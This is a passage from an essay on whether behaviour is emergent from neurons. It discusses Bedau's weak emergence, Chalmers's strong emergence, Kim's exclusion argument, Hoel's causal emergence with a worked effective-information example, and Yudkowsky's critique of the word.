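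His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours were alive.

A horizontal row of three living cells becomes a column at the next step. The middle cell has two living neighbours, so it survives, while each end cell has one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three living neighbours, so they come alive. The same rules turn the column back into a row at the following step. We therefore know that it will be a row after a million steps without working through them, so its state at that step is not weakly emergent.

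The R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life, starts with only five living cells. It spreads irregularly and releases gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. The only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, and it settled down after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

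That claim is hard to establish. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's behavior can't be predicted by a shortcut, and he relies on nobody having found one. Others object that "derivable only by simulation" describes our knowledge and not the world, which *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to the philosopher Jessica Wilson. *Emergence Made Ontological* (Huneman 2008) defends a similar definition by arguing that whether a simulation can be compressed into fewer steps does not depend on our abilities. This seems right, but a process that allows a small saving differs so little from one that allows none that it may be better to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree.

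Weak emergence suits the argument about neurons better than Broad's kind does. However, if a brain's behaviour is weakly emergent, the complete micro-level facts determine it, and Bedau accepts that someone with those facts could in principle predict it with certainty.

Premise 4 does not by itself establish weak emergence, because although Bedau counts chaos among the sources of weak emergence, a system can have either one without the other. The doubling rule is chaotic, yet we can skip straight to its ninth step by multiplying the starting number by 512 and dropping the whole part. Starting from 0.137, this gives 70.144, which becomes 0.144. Each cell of the R pentomino is either alive or dead, so a forecaster can know its starting state exactly, but still cannot skip ahead to a later step.

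Premise 2, about specific connections, gives better support. If the details of the connections average out, a formula can replace the simulation, as it did for the number of patterns a Hopfield network can store. A property that depends on which neuron contacts which may have no such formula. So far, researchers have mostly found out whether a model circuit produces the right rhythm by running it. But nobody has shown that brains lack shortcuts, and each one researchers find will make the brain a little less emergent in this sense.

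To forecast what a brain will do, a simulation also has to run faster than the brain. The Fugaku simulation of a mouse's cortex was too slow, so even an accurate answer would have come after the mouse had acted, but a faster computer would solve that problem.

### Consciousness and behaviour

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguished two ideas that philosophers and scientists often confuse. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if those truths are only unexpected, which is a looser standard than Bedau's. A lone glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out where it will be at any later step, and Bedau would not count its position as weakly emergent. Chalmers would count the glider, because its existence is unexpected given the rules.

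If anything is strongly emergent from physics, the known kinds of physical law are not enough to explain it. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, which is consciousness, the fact that there is something it feels like to be a person. One argument he mentions is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Another is that we can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. He still thinks that duplicating a person's brain would duplicate their experience, but because of a further law of nature that is not part of physics. Broad's law connecting ammonia with its smell would be such a law.

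Many physicalists reject both arguments. They say that a scientist who saw red for the first time would gain a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, or a new ability to recognise and imagine the colour. They also say that we can imagine impossible things, as someone who knew no chemistry might imagine water that was not H2O. The dispute is unresolved, and someone on either side of it could accept or reject all five premises.

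Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion gives little support to the thesis about behaviour. He distinguishes emergent qualities, such as the look of red, from emergent behaviour. A scientist who could not deduce what red looks like to a person might still predict that the person would say "that's red", because saying it is a movement of the lips, tongue and chest. Chalmers also expects that an ideal reasoner with all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest of chemistry, biology and economics.

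Strongly emergent behaviour would require laws that take effect only when matter forms certain large-scale arrangements. In a brain, a neuron would sometimes do something that its membrane, inputs and surroundings could not explain. Chalmers finds this coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it, and he suggests quantum measurement as the most likely place to look. The experiments on worms and flies do not support the idea either. When predictions from the wiring failed, the causes researchers identified included neuropeptides, gap junctions and missing background activity, which are all micro-level.

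Bedau is harsher, calling the idea that a whole could have causal powers over and above those of its parts "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that philosophers who wanted scientific support for it kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old, which suggests the research programme was not thriving.

### Can a whole push its parts around?

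If a mental state is something over and above the neurons, it should affect what happens, but Kim argued that it cannot. He assumed, as Broad did, that the same brain state always brings the same mental state with it. Suppose a toothache causes a wish for an aspirin, and both mental states are emergent.

1. The toothache emerges from a brain state, P. The wish emerges from a later brain state, P*.
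2. Whenever P* occurs, the wish occurs too, whatever happened earlier.
3. The toothache can therefore cause the wish only by causing P*. This is downward causation, in which a mental state acts on neurons.
4. P is enough for the toothache, and the toothache is enough for P*, so P is enough for P*.
5. The toothache is not a middle link in a chain from P to P*, because emergence is not a kind of causation. P does not first occur and then produce the toothache.
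6. P therefore already accounts for P*. Either the toothache does nothing, or P* has two complete causes, and so does every other effect of a mental state on the brain.

Neither result suits emergentists, who think emergent properties contribute something new. Kim left open one way for the toothache to remain a cause. We could define pain as whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically causes wincing and avoidance. If neuroscientists then found that P is that state in people, having a toothache would be having P, and the toothache would cause whatever P causes. But pain would then be reducible, and so not emergent. Kim also doubted that such a definition could capture how pain feels.

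One reply disputes the third step. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, sees no tension between saying that an earlier event caused the wish and saying that P* underlies it. Another reply uses a different idea of causation, in which a cause is something that makes a difference to the effect. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's redness seems to explain the peck better than its exact shade does, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, if many slightly different brain states would have given the man a toothache and sent him looking for an aspirin, the toothache may be a better candidate for the cause than the exact state P. This is the most persuasive reply, and it draws on degeneracy. It lets us count the toothache as a cause,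 but it doesn't show that the toothache adds any force to what the neurons do.

A strong emergentist can also resist the fourth step. P may be enough for P* only because a law of emergence connects P with the toothache, which would make the toothache part of the reason that P is enough. Kim would answer that the emergentist must still explain how the toothache contributes if it is not a link in the causal chain from P to P*. Weak emergence avoids the problem with fewer assumptions, because on Bedau's account a whole's influence on its parts consists entirely of what the parts do to one another.

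This dispute makes little difference to prediction. All of these positions allow that P is enough for P*, so someone who knew P and every relevant law could predict the next brain state. The positions differ on which event counts as the cause.

### Nothing left to predict, something left to cause

Some neuroscientists accept that point about prediction but reject Kim's conclusion. In *Causal reductionism and causal structures* (2021), Grasso and Albantakis, with Jonathan Lang and Giulio Tononi, argued that once we account for the state of every neuron, there is "nothing left to predict" but there can be "plenty left to be caused".

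Even in a tiny circuit, one neuron's activity can predict another's without causing it. Suppose neuron A drives both B and B′, and only B connects to C. Recordings of B′ would predict C's firing perfectly, because B′ fires whenever B does. But stimulating B′ with light would not affect C.

To show that pairs of neurons can be causes, the team simulated frogs that hunt two kinds of small bug. The frogs jump left to catch left-bugs and right to catch right-bugs. A super-bug is a left-bug and a right-bug joined at the tail, and it eats frogs, so the frogs escape by jumping over it. One species has three central neurons, one for each kind of bug. Another species behaves the same way with only two. When these frogs see a super-bug, their left-bug and right-bug neurons both fire, and together they produce the jump over it.

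If only single neurons count as causes and effects, the super-bug causes a neuron to fire in the three-neuron frog but never appears as a cause in the two-neuron frog, where its left half sets off one neuron and its right half the other. The same account fits two half-frogs, each with one central neuron, that happen to sit side by side in front of a super-bug and leap away in opposite directions. It therefore leaves out the fact that the two-neuron frog has evolved a way of detecting super-bugs, while the half-frogs were only lucky.

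To test for a joint cause, the team splits the pair, on paper, into two independent parts and checks whether this changes the probability of the cause or the effect. It does in the two-neuron frog, so the pair counts as a mechanism in its own right, but the split makes no difference in the half-frogs.

The example is a good argument against listing causes one neuron at a time, but a weaker one against reductionism as a view about what exists. The wiring shows that the two neurons belong to one circuit in the frog and to separate animals in the other case, so the micro level already contains the information that distinguishes a detector from a coincidence. The authors agree that the individual neurons are enough to predict everything the frog does. Their argument is about explanation and doesn't support the claim that behaviour is unpredictable from neurons.

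### When a coarser description carries more information

The same article describes a small system in which grouping two input units into one raised the strength of a cause from 0.46 to 0.56 on the team's scale. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls this kind of increase causal emergence, an idea he had developed with Albantakis and Tononi in a 2013 paper. The measure he used then, effective information, is simpler and can be illustrated with a circuit that has four possible states.

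Suppose A, B and C are three firing patterns that store the same memory, and D is a pattern that stores a different one. The circuit moves at random among A, B and C, but once in D it stays there. The table gives the probability of each next state.

| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Next is D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
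| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now imagine that an experimenter puts the circuit into each state equally often and records what happens next. Effective information is how much, on average, the chosen state reveals about the next one:

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}$$

Here n is the number of states, pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j, and p̄ⱼ is the average of column j, which is 1/4 for every column in the table. The sum is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, for each of the rows A, B and C, and log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for row D. The average over the four rows is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or 0.81 bits.

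The circuit can also be described only by which memory it stores. This gives two states, "A, B or C" and "D", and each always leads to itself. Setting each state equally often gives exactly 1 bit, so this coarse description is more informative than the detailed one. According to Hoel, this is because the grouping removes the noise of wandering among A, B and C, which makes no difference to the memory, and merges states with the same effects.

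Critics objected that the comparison changes the experiment along with the description. The experimenter chose D a quarter of the time in the detailed version and half of the time in the coarse one. If she keeps the four states but chooses D half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. Every experiment on the groups is also an experiment on the states inside them, so the best detailed experiment always gives at least as much information as the best coarse one.

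In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel related the measure to channel capacity, the most information a communication line can carry, and argued that some systems use their full causal capacity only under a coarse description. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst replied in 2021 that effective information supports emergence only in what we can know. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the equal chances come from the analyst, not the system. They also pointed out that "set the circuit to A, B or C" is ambiguous if the three states have different effects. The grouping is harmless in the example because the effects are the same, but those of real firing patterns rarely will be.

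In 2022, Hoel and Renzo Comolatti reported that more than a dozen other measures of causation are also higher for the coarse description in some systems, which makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one formula. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) revises Hoel's theory, building it on more basic ideas such as how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. The new version measures what each of a system's levels of description adds to the account of causes that the others miss, whereas the earlier one picked out a single best level. Whether this answers the critics depends on whether the new measure is free of arbitrary choices, which is still open to argument.

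In either version, the coarse table can be calculated from the detailed one, but not the reverse. Causal emergence therefore cannot show that behaviour doesn't follow from facts about neurons. It gives the thesis more modest support, because if a brain's useful regularities are mostly at the level of memories or decisions, a researcher who studies neurons one at a time may miss them even with excellent data. Something similar happened in Brennan and Proekt's worms, where the two loops carried over from one worm to another but the activity of single neurons did not.

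### What the word has to supply

In *Conflicting emergences* (2019), Federico Turkheimer and colleagues asked what kind of emergence a theory of the brain should rely on. They classed two well-known theories as relying on strong emergence: the free energy principle, which holds that brains act to reduce their surprise at what they sense, and Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness, which also supplied the principles behind the frog analysis. They objected that such theories are only loosely tied to biological mechanisms, so each may be just one of many that fit the same observations. They preferred models that start with biologically plausible units, such as networks of oscillators, and generate the macro-level behaviour from them.

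This is sensible advice about modelling, and the half-centre oscillator shows what it can achieve. Classifying causal emergence as strong is more doubtful. Everything about the simulated frogs can in principle be deduced from their neurons, so the causal analysis does not need strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, though the theory of consciousness might.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, which is to the word itself. In his essay "The Futility of Emergence" (2007), he argued that calling intelligence an emergent product of neurons explains nothing. He suggested deleting "emergent" and checking whether the sentence has lost anything. "Intelligence is a product of neurons" leads to the same predictions. So does "intelligence is a magical product of neurons", which sounds worse only because we know that magic is no explanation. He did not object to saying that something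 emerges from its parts if the writer goes on to explain how.

The objection is right about much ordinary use of the word "emergence". If a property is emergent whenever the parts lack it or it is not a simple sum of theirs, then nearly every property is emergent. Wimsatt found that only mass passed his test for being such a sum. The physicist Sean Carroll similarly complains that definitions of emergence tend to rest on vague or subjective criteria (*Emergence and Layers of Reality*).

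To meet the objection, a definition of emergence has to specify which facts about the parts we may use, what we still cannot do with those facts, and what discovery would prove a claim of emergence wrong. Some of the definitions in this section meet the last requirement better than others.

| Claim about a property | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody could deduce it from the parts and their arrangement (Broad) | A derivation that uses only rules learned from simpler systems |
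| Only a simulation can reveal it (Bedau) | A shortcut that skips the steps |
| It changes what neurons do, beyond what physics allows | Neurons in a behaving animal that always do what their membranes, inputs and surroundings imply |
| It is an experience that physical facts leave open (Chalmers) | No experiment that anyone has agreed on |
| A coarse description is more informative about causes | A detailed description that does as well in a fair comparison |

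A claim of emergence that meets these conditions is worth testing, but we still need a separate explanation of the behavior. On some definitions, the leech's heartbeat emerges from neurons that inhibit each other, but it is the account of their calcium and H currents that explains why they take turns.
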